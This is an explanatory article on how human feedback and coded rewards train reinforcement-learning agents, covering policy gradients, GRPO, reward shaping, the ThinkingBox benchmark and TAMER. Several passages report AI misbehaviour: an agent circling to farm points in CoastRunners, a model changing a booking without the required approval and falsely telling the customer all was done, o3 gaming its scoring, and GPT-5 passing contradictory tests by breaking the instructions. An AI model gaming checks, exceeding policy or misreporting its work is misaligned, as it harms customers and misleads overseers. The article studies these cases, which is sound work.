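# How human feedback is stored and used to train agents: direct feedback compared with learned and hand-written reward functions

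## How a reward signal reaches an agent's policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent, a program that takes actions in an environment such as a video game, a factory floor or a conversation with a customer. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase a number called the reward. In supervised learning, the more familiar kind, a model learns from examples that include the right answer. A reinforcement-learning agent instead tries actions and receives a reward that indicates how well they went, but not what would have gone better.

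Engineers traditionally wrote a program to compute the reward, for example from the score in a game or the distance a simulated robot had walked. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what program would suit a household robot or a car in city traffic, a question with no easy answer. People often recognise good behaviour in such settings long before they can write a formula for it. This explains the interest in human feedback, which is any judgement by a person on an agent's behaviour, whether a rating, a comparison, a correction or a reaction. Such judgements can enter training at different points, which determines what the system must save and whether a person has to be present while the agent learns.

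### Once round the training loop

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses *Montezuma's Revenge* as its running example. In this Atari game, the player moves a small figure through rooms full of traps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is either the current screen image or a stack of recent images that makes motion visible. This observation serves as the state, the agent's description of its situation. The agent chooses an action from a fixed list of moves, and the game engine then produces the next image and a reward, the points just scored. The training software records the state, action, reward and next state. From time to time, the learning algorithm uses these records to adjust the agent, which then resumes play. One recorded attempt from start to finish is called a rollout.

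The algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each available action. Training changes the agent's behaviour by changing the network's weights, the many numbers that its output depends on. When the agent is a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), although Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, observes that many implementations treat the whole answer as one action.

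Points in *Montezuma's Revenge* are rare. Most steps pay nothing, and a well-timed jump may pay off only much later, so the reward on a single step is a poor guide to whether the action was a good one. Algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of rewards over an attempt, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 points ten steps ahead counts for about 35 points now.

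The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it if it keeps following its current policy. The value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. Zhang and colleagues define the advantage as the action's value minus the state's value. It measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in the same state. Suppose the policy earns 10 points on average from a certain ledge, while jumping earns 12 and waiting earns 7. Jumping has an advantage of +2 and waiting has an advantage of −3. The subtraction matters because whether a return is good depends on the state. If the policy averaged 20 points from the ledge, a jump that earned 12 would have an advantage of −8.

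### From a number to a change in the weights

The basic policy-gradient update turns an advantage into a change of behaviour:

change in weights = α × A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The step size α is a small positive number that sets how far one update moves the weights. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise as each weight increased. The last factor is therefore the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. The formula is the same whether A comes from game points, a person's rating or the output of a second network.

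A simple example is a policy with one state, two actions and two weights. Each weight is a preference for one action, and the softmax function converts preferences into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Only the difference between the preferences affects the probabilities. McGill University's lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) give the example of adding 1000 to both, which changes nothing. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The agent takes the first action, and a person watching gives feedback of +1, which the algorithm uses as the advantage. The step size is 0.5.

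For a softmax policy, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability is 1 minus its probability for its own preference, and minus the other action's probability for the other preference. Here that gives +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying by the step size and by the feedback gives changes of +0.25 and −0.25. The new probability of the first action is

e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25) = 1.284 / 2.063 ≈ 62%.

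Feedback of −1 would have lowered the action's probability to 38%. A second +1 on the same action would raise it from 62% to about 71%, a smaller change because the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 100%.

The method in McGill University's slides subtracts a baseline, the average reward so far, from each reward before updating the policy. A human trainer's rating therefore affects the policy only to the extent that it differs from that trainer's average. If the ratings already average +1, another +1 becomes zero and leaves the policy unchanged.

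Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and commonly used for language models, adds a clip to this scheme. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the agent collected the data, moving it further in the same direction no longer increases the training objective.

### Saved experience and saved judgements

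Training with human feedback can produce two sets of data: the agent's experience, recorded as steps and rollouts, and a feedback store of human judgements, each attached to the behaviour it judges. Kaufmann and colleagues give a generic algorithm that keeps the two separate. In each round, the system selects behaviour from the saved experience, asks a person to judge it, adds the answers to the feedback store, and fits a reward model to the whole store. The agent then gathers new experience, which the algorithm uses with the refitted model to update the policy. The two sets are easy to confuse because records of experience also contain rewards, but a machine can generate millions of steps of experience, while a person must supply every judgement in the feedback store.

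How long experience stays useful for training depends on the algorithm. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games, estimates the value of each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Each recorded step contains the reward and next state that followed an action in a given state, and this record stays accurate however much the policy has changed since. DQN therefore keeps its past steps in a replay buffer and samples from it repeatedly. Methods that can train on data from older policies are called off-policy, and Kaufmann and colleagues credit them with learning more from each sample. If the stored rewards came from a fitted model that has since been refitted, they are out of date and the system has to recompute them, a step known as relabelling.

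On-policy methods train only on data from the current policy. PPO is one of them, and OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that it explores by sampling from the latest version of its policy. The two-action policy shows why old data causes problems. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. When the policy picks each action half the time, the average reward is 0.5 and the first action's advantage is +0.5. Once it picks the first action 90% of the time, the average is 0.9 and the advantage is +0.1, so a saved advantage of +0.5 is five times too large. The old data also contains the second action half the time, though the current policy would pick it only 10% of the time. An algorithm can reweight old samples by the ratio of new probability to old, but over a thousand-token answer those ratios multiply, and a few samples can dominate the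 update. On-policy methods therefore usually train on a batch of rollouts, discard it and collect another.

Discarding data after one update is wasteful, and considerably so when training language models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO, has the model write a group of answers to one prompt. It computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, and correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Generating the answers takes most of the computation in training. According to *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026), standard GRPO uses each answer for only one update, even a rare correct one.

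Yoo and colleagues built a replay buffer that deletes any rollout more than ten training steps old. Each update uses all the fresh rollouts plus half as many from the buffer, favoring those with large positive or negative advantages. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose over plain GRPO by 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 percentage points, respectively. The largest gain is the least certain, because the 4-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.25 points across training runs. On that model, two simpler buffers that drew each batch from a single pool of old and fresh rollouts did worse than no buffer, scoring 26.9% and 26.0% compared with 27.8%.

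Old rollouts can therefore be reused, but within rather tight limits. *Buffer Matters* (2026) attributes the instability to rollouts that entered the buffer at different stages of training and so reflect different policies. It also suggests that replaying old successes may tie the model to lines of reasoning it already has. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives a more practical reason why most work on language models stays on-policy. Generating a fresh rollout only requires running the model, which is easy compared with moving a robot, while long answers with a reward only at the end make it hard to estimate values from old data.

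A record that a person preferred one answer to another remains true after the policy changes, so a system that discards its rollouts within minutes may keep its human feedback for months. The stored feedback can still become less relevant if the policy begins to produce behaviour unlike anything in it.

Many language-model agents also save notes to themselves. An agent may write down that a user wants metric units, or that a certain command failed, and the software puts the note back into its prompt in a later session. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the agent's output as a function of the model's weights and the text it retrieves. The notes change only the text. Deleting them returns the agent to its earlier behavior, whereas a policy trained from a replay buffer keeps what it learned even if the buffer is later deleted. A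 correction saved as a note is human feedback, but it involves no reward or policy update.

The boundary is not perfectly clear. In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), the agent turns its accumulated context into question-and-answer pairs whenever the prompt fills up, and a brief round of training writes these into a small set of fast-changing weights. This training is supervised learning on text and uses no reward. A comparison version carries a summary forward in the prompt and leaves those weights unchanged.

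### Three routes for the reward

Direct feedback is used to update the policy without a reward function in between. In the form that Zhang and colleagues describe, a trainer watches the agent and reacts immediately to each action, much as in the two-action example. Other methods apply saved judgements directly to the policy. This feedback can be hard to interpret. A press of a "good" button might represent a reward for this one step, the action's long-run value, or its advantage over what the agent usually does, and researchers have built algorithms on each of these interpretations.

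A reward model is a network fitted to stored human judgements that predicts a reward for new behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues see several benefits in using one instead of training the policy directly on feedback. Fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning, and engineers can test it separately from the policy. People need to judge only a fraction of the agent's behaviour, and the agent can practise on the rest without waiting for them. However, the reward keeps changing if the system refits the model during training. The model is also typically fitted to reproduce people's comparisons between behaviours, and one that does this well may still work badly for training a policy.

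With a hand-written reward function, a program computes the reward from observations, actions or the final state. People apply their judgement once, when they write the code, and the program can then score any number of attempts with little further effort. But the code can reward the wrong behaviour if it omits part of what its designers want. If success is rare, designers often add smaller rewards for things that usually accompany it, and the agent may learn to collect these without ever succeeding. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. It can also happen with learned reward models, because a policy can exploit a model's errors as readily as a programmer's omissions.

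### The same +1 as a training example

In the two-action example, the direct route applied the person's +1 immediately, raising the probability of the first action from 50% to 62%. The system then had no need to keep the judgement, because its whole effect was already in the two preferences. If the software instead only saves the state, the first action and the +1 in a feedback store, the policy doesn't change, and the probability of the first action stays at 50%.

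A reward model now trains on that line. Suppose it starts by predicting 0 for both actions, and each pass over the data closes half the gap between the prediction and the label. Its prediction for the first action rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches 1 with further passes. The reward model can then supply a reward of nearly +1 whenever the agent takes the first action, without further input from the person, and the policy-gradient update runs as before. With a reward of exactly +1 and no baseline, three such attempts raise the probability of the first action to 62%, 71% and 76%, all from a single human judgement that could be used for thousands of updates.

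But nobody has judged the second action. A model that kept a separate entry for each action would leave the second action's predicted reward at 0. A neural network shares its weights across inputs, so training on the first action will generally change its prediction for the second, and for states the person never saw. The reward model is useful because it makes these predictions, but they may be wrong.

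An accidental button press also has different effects on the two routes. On the direct route, it pushes the policy the wrong way once, and later feedback can reverse that. The reward model repeats the error every time it scores the action, but an engineer who finds the saved line can delete it and refit the model. If the system on the direct route has kept no record, the engineer has nothing to delete, because the +1 survives only as a quarter-point shift in two weights, mixed in with every update since.

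## Rewards computed by code: a simulated runner and a database check

HalfCheetah, a simulated runner on which researchers test learning algorithms, receives a reward twenty times per simulated second. A language-model agent in ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, receives one only after its conversation with a customer ends. In both cases a program computes the reward, and no person watches the agent while it trains. People wrote these programs, and their choices in writing them determine what the agents learn.

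### One step of the runner

The runner is a flat, two-dimensional robot with nine body parts. Its torso and head are rigid, and the agent moves the thigh, shin and foot of one front leg and one back leg. Each action consists of six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torque (turning force) at six joints. Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice environments for reinforcement learning, supplies the simulation together with its reward function. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation page for this environment, the reward for one step is

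reward = w₁ × (distance moved forward / time) − w₂ × (sum of the squared torques)

By default w₁ is 1, w₂ is 0.1 and a step lasts 0.05 seconds. Suppose the runner moves forward 0.10 m while all six torques are at 0.5. Its speed is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0 metres per second. The squared torques add up to 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which the cost weight reduces to 0.15. The reward is therefore

2.0 − 0.15 = 1.85.

The second term discourages large torques. With all six torques at their maximum of 1, the penalty would be 0.6 instead of 0.15, so the extra effort would raise the reward only if it moved the runner more than 2.25 cm further in that step. The designers chose this trade-off between speed and effort, and Gymnasium lets users set a different weight.

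An attempt lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and never ends early. If every step were like this one, the runner would cover 100 m and collect a total of 1,850. The undiscounted sum of the speed terms depends only on where the runner finishes. A step backwards subtracts what the same distance forwards added, so the agent can't gain anything by rocking back and forth.

However, it can run in ways nobody intended. The observation includes the angle of the body, but the reward function doesn't use it, so a runner that slid on its back at the same speed and torques would also earn 1.85. A particular style of movement, such as walking on one leg, is harder to write as a formula, and researchers have used human comparisons for such cases.

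The training software writes the reward into the record of the step, beside the action that earned it:

| Field | Saved value |
|---|---|
| State | 17 numbers: the runner's height, angles and velocities before the step |
| Action | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Reward | 1.85 |
| Next state | the same 17 measurements after the step |

By default, the 17 numbers leave out the runner's horizontal position, so the two saved states don't show how far it moved. An engineer who later wanted a penalty weight of 0.5 could still correct the saved reward of 1.85. The saved torques give the old penalty of 0.15, and adding it back recovers the speed of 2.0. Subtracting the new penalty of 0.75 gives a reward of 1.25. Changing a hand-written reward function therefore makes a replay buffer out of date, just as refitting a reward model does, but here the correction is exact and needs no neural network.

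### Sparse rewards and shaping

HalfCheetah is an easy case, because a program can measure progress at every step. Many tasks offer only a sparse reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else. An agent that must choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row, for example, will succeed by guessing about once in 1,024 attempts. The other attempts all earn zero, which gives the algorithm no way to distinguish good choices from bad ones. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that a reward that matches the true aim of a task is often sparse and hard to learn from, so experts tend to replace it with a dense reward, which varies from step to step and is usually found by trial and error.

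Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called shaping, and it can backfire. Suppose an agent in a corridor earns +1 for each step towards the exit and nothing for a step back. It can pace back and forth without ever leaving, earning +1 every two steps. Researchers met this problem in the 1990s when they rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and it learned to ride in loops.

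Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for instance minus the number of steps to the exit. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same because these extra rewards cancel when the algorithm adds them up. Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, their discounted sum is

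[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends only on where the attempt began, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero, so the result is the same.

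In a corridor with the exit three steps away and γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight out earns shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which total 3.0 after discounting. If it takes a step forward, goes back and then walks out, it earns 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which also total 3.0 after discounting. If reaching the exit earns a further reward of 10, that reward is worth 8.1 on the direct route, where it arrives at the third step, and about 6.6 on the detour, where it arrives at the fifth. The direct route is better by the same margin with shaping as without it.

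This kind of shaping lowers the value of a state and of every action there by the same Φ(s), so the true advantages don't change either. It helps by giving the agent information sooner. The first step in the right direction earns 1.2 immediately, before the agent has ever found the exit.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless designers know more about the environment, only extra rewards that come from a potential are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The exception is rescaling the original reward by a positive factor, which is always safe. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly an agent will learn, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning. Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward.

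CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is the classic example of a wrong original reward. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

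The learning algorithm worked correctly. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Circling the lagoon scored more than any normal completion of the course, so no potential function would have made finishing the better policy. The post suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles.

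### Checking the result of a whole attempt

Sparse rewards have become common again with language models, because a program can check some of their results quite reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with two kinds of rule-based reward. An accuracy reward compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran its program against test cases. A format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated markers.

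DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model at this stage. It reported that such a model may be prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining it would take more computing resources and complicate the process. But fixed rules only work for tasks with checkable answers, so when DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-R1 on general requests, it went back to reward models for human preferences.

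A customer-service agent's work is harder to check than a mathematics answer because the work consists of changes to a company's records. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. A program that examined only the reply could easily count this as a success.

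ThinkingBox examines the records instead. Every attempt starts from the same data, here an empty special-requests field and an open support ticket. A second language model plays the traveller and reveals the booking reference and room preference only if the agent asks for them. The agent can change the records only through a fixed set of tools. When the conversation ends, the program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and compares it with the hash of the expected database. The hashes match only if the booking contains the request, the ticket shows the right resolution and nothing else has changed.

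The order of the agent's steps doesn't matter. Microsoft notes that a test for one specific sequence of tool calls would reject valid solutions, such as reading the ticket before the booking. But the database doesn't show whether the agent met one requirement of the quiet-room task, which is to tell the traveller that the room is subject to availability. The agent can phrase this in many ways, so another language model reads the reply and answers a yes-or-no question about it.

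*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on ThinkingBox, defines the reward as the product of all the checks. Each check returns 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the reward 0. The agent receives the reward once, at the end, and zero at every earlier step.

The strict check catches many failures that weaker tests would pass. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81%, the agent had ended the conversation properly and made at least one tool call that changes records. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A reward function based on those signs would have given full reward to most of the failures, and training on it would have made them more likely. The full comparison also found unrequested changes in 43% of the failed attempts.

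### From pass or fail to an update

Microsoft used the same verdict as a reward to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The algorithm was GRPO, with each group made up of several attempts at one task. Suppose the agent tries a task eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

pass: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
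fail: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The update then makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. GRPO needs no second network to estimate how well the policy normally does, since the other attempts at the same task provide the comparison. The size of the advantage depends on how unusual the result was:

| Passes in 8 attempts | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
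|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero. The model learns nothing from that group, although running it took as much computation as any other.

The row with seven passes shows why the software should separate crashes from failed attempts. If a server breaks down during the eighth attempt and the software records a 0, the algorithm applies an advantage of −2.65 to behaviour that may have been good. The version of ThinkingBox in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* reports infrastructure failures separately and never converts them into failed tasks.

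GRPO also gives the same advantage to everything the agent did in an attempt. The blog post *GRPO without the maths* (2026) explains that an agent may reason badly at the start and still reach the right result, and the algorithm won't necessarily make the bad reasoning less likely. Bad steps become less likely only if they occur more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. According to the post, this makes the method less suitable for long tasks.

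Because uniform groups, in which every attempt gets the same result, are useless, Li and colleagues chose their training tasks by difficulty. They ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task, estimated its chance of success and kept tasks on which that chance was between about 8% and 90%. Even so, 51% of groups of eight would be uniform at a success rate of 8%, and 43% at a rate of 90%. This left 187 tasks, none of which is among the benchmark's 507. Each training step used 18 groups of eight attempts, or 144 conversations, and the software replaced any uniform group. They did not use a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model.

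### What the training changed

In one benchmark task, a traveller wants to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), Microsoft's own account of the training, reports that the original model made the change anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller that everything was done. After 50 training steps, the model left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20 attempts.

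Across the benchmark, the share of successful attempts rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, and the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. Li and colleagues also trained two other Qwen models by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The 27-billion-parameter model improved from 32.94% to 53.17%, and the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 5.65% to 13.33%.

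Training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the project, reports that the number of tasks Qwen3.8-27B solved at least once in 20 attempts fell from 453 to 446. This drop could be chance, but there was clearly no gain comparable to the near-tripling of tasks passed every time. Microsoft's researchers suggest that the model concentrated on approaches that often worked and lost some that had rarely worked. This is consistent with GRPO, which can reinforce a solution only if the model finds it in at least one attempt of a group.

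The trained model's average is above the 58.31% of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's much stronger general model. But GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on every one of 20 attempts, more than twice as many as the trained Qwen model, so the averages alone are a misleading measure of how dependable the two models are. It is also unclear how far the improvement extends to other kinds of work. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's post on the training describes the benchmark as covering different domains from the training tasks, while the README file in the code repository describes new tasks from the same domains. Microsoft has not released the 187 training tasks, so this is hard to settle.

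### Human judgement inside the code

People's judgements went into the checks rather than into ratings of these attempts, so the system needs no feedback store. People designed the workflows and specified the starting records, the company policies and the correct final state of each database. Reviewers inspected all 507 benchmark cases by hand. Each task has exactly one correct final state, so the designers left out tasks with several defensible outcomes.

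On 477 of the 507 tasks, the check does not cover the agent's final reply, so an agent that updates the records correctly but misinforms the customer still passes. Li and colleagues accepted this gap to avoid the variation in verdicts that a language-model judge would introduce. The other 30 tasks use such a judge, so a small part of this hand-written reward is learned.

The simulated customer can also cause errors by inventing a detail that leads the agent to the wrong record. Two language models checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample of 60, so the true rate may well be lower.

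Checks also contain ordinary mistakes. *Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Makeshift, 2026) reports that a Microsoft audit of two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0, flagged 22 flawed tasks. Sometimes a check works as designed but measures the wrong thing. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries. A common reward for this task compares the rows returned by the model's query with those returned by a reference query, but two queries can return the same rows without meaning the same thing. If every customer in a test database placed an order in 2025, a query for all customers returns the same rows as a query for customers with orders in 2025. Zhu and colleagues had experts verify the training data and changed the reward, and their model exceeded human accuracy (92.96%) on a standard benchmark.

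A capable agent can also look for gaps on purpose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested this might be because the model could see the entire scoring function in the research tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested this more directly, with programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 did so on 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, and hiding the tests from the models reduced the rate to nearly zero. ThinkingBox likewise hides its checks and the expected records, so the agent cannot read or edit them. Over thousands of attempts, however, a policy can still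 drift in ways the checks do not cover, such as in the accuracy of a final reply that does not affect the reward.

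## Button presses used to fit a model of the trainer: TAMER

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns only from these key presses, whereas in ThinkingBox people put their judgement into code before training began. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* and tested it on Tetris and a simulated car.

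The button presses train a reward model that predicts how the trainer would rate each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The presses therefore affect the policy only indirectly, through the model. Methods now used for language models also train a reward model on human feedback, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first of these methods.

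### One key press in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall into a well, and the player clears a row by filling it. TAMER treats the final placement of a piece as one action. While the next piece falls, the trainer can judge the last placement by pressing "p" for positive or "n" for negative. Knox and Stone told trainers they could press several times to make a judgement stronger, or not press at all. The software combines the presses into a number, h.

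The model works from features, numbers that describe how a placement would change the board. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Ĥ(s, a) is the approval that the model predicts for action a in state s. The algorithm then repeats the same loop at every time step:

1. Read h, the trainer's feedback since the previous step.
2. If h is not zero, compute the error, which is h minus the approval predicted for the last action.
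3. Change each weight by step size × error × feature.
4. Observe the new state and predict the approval for every available action.
5. Take the action with the highest prediction and keep its features for the next round.

Suppose there are only two features, the number of new holes (empty cells with blocks above them) and the rise in the tallest column. Both weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.01. The agent places a piece that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one row, and the trainer presses "n" once, so h = −1. The model predicted 0, so the error is −1. The weight for holes changes by 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02 and the weight for height by −0.01.

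For the next piece, the agent can either create one hole or raise the tallest column by one row. The trainer has judged neither placement, but one button press has changed the model's predictions to −0.02 for the first and −0.01 for the second, so the agent chooses the second.

If the agent repeated the bad placement, the model would predict an approval of −0.05, although the trainer gave it −1. With such small steps, the predictions may never reach the trainer's ratings. Knox and Stone argue that this doesn't matter as long as the model ranks the actions in the same order as the trainer would, because the agent uses only the ranking.

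TAMER also works without random exploration. If the agent keeps making a placement the trainer dislikes, repeated disapproval lowers the predicted feedback for that placement until another placement ranks higher, and the agent tries that one. This could fail if the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

### Why silence and future reward don't count

When h = 0, the algorithm skips the update, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied with the agent. If the algorithm treated silence as a rating of zero, every unrated repetition of a good action would pull that action's predicted approval towards zero, and the agent could unlearn what it had been doing well. This mattered in the Tetris experiment, where most trainers stopped giving feedback after the fifth of ten games, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

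TAMER also ignores future reward, whereas most reinforcement-learning agents try to maximise the return. Knox and Stone designed it this way because, in their view, the trainer has already thought about the future. A person who sees a piece cover a deep gap knows that it will cause trouble several pieces later and disapproves immediately, so the button press is a label for the action itself.

The difference is easy to see beside Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. Its error at each step is

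r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where Q is the estimated value of an action and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If h replaces the reward r and the discount factor γ is 0, this becomes h − Q(s, a), which is TAMER's error. Knox and Stone published this conversion as a recipe. The other steps are to choose the best-rated action every time, skip the update when h = 0, stop spreading each error over earlier steps, and consider a step size of 0.01 or less.

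Ignoring future approval makes TAMER's algorithm simpler but gives the trainer more work. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, acknowledge that the trainer has to micromanage the agent. For example, if a trainer approves only when a robot reaches its destination, TAMER cannot credit that approval to the steps that led there. By 2013, Knox and Stone had developed a method that took future approval into account, but TAMER still did better on many complex tasks.

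### Which action a late press refers to

A Tetris trainer has more than a second to judge each placement. The second test, Mountain Car, is much faster. The car starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The agent chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assume that people need at least 200 milliseconds to react, so the agent has already started another action by the time a press arrives.

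TAMER therefore divides each press among several recent steps. It starts from a probability density f(x) for the trainer's delay of x seconds. The credit for a step is the probability that the press referred to it:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂.

Here the step ended t₁ seconds before the press and began t₂ seconds before it. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 within that range and 0 outside it, so the credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds by which the step overlaps the range. If the press arrives just as a step ends, the credits are:

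| Step | Seconds before the press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. TAMER multiplies the features of each step by that step's credit, adds the results and makes one update, as if the trainer had judged a single action with those combined features.

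This method can credit the wrong action for an individual press. Suppose the car accelerates left for the two oldest steps in the table and then switches to the right, and a trainer with quick reactions presses "p" 0.3 seconds after the switch. Accelerating left receives 0.75 of the credit and accelerating right receives 0.25, even though the trainer was approving the switch to the right. Knox and Stone expected such errors to have little effect, because the credit is spread over recent events.

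The agent needs to remember each step only while the trainer could still be responding to it, which is 0.6 seconds in Mountain Car. The algorithm uses each press once, to update the reward model's weights. Plain TAMER therefore keeps those weights and a short window of recent steps, but no record of the feedback. If an engineer later found that trainers took 0.8 seconds to react, they could not reassign the credit for past presses.

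### Results with human trainers

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Each practised on two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. They compared the results with published figures for other methods:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
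| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last two are policy-search methods, which try out many policies and build on the most successful. They learned nothing in the first hundred games or more but eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as the TAMER agents. TAMER learned faster, though the count of three games leaves out the trainers' two practice runs.

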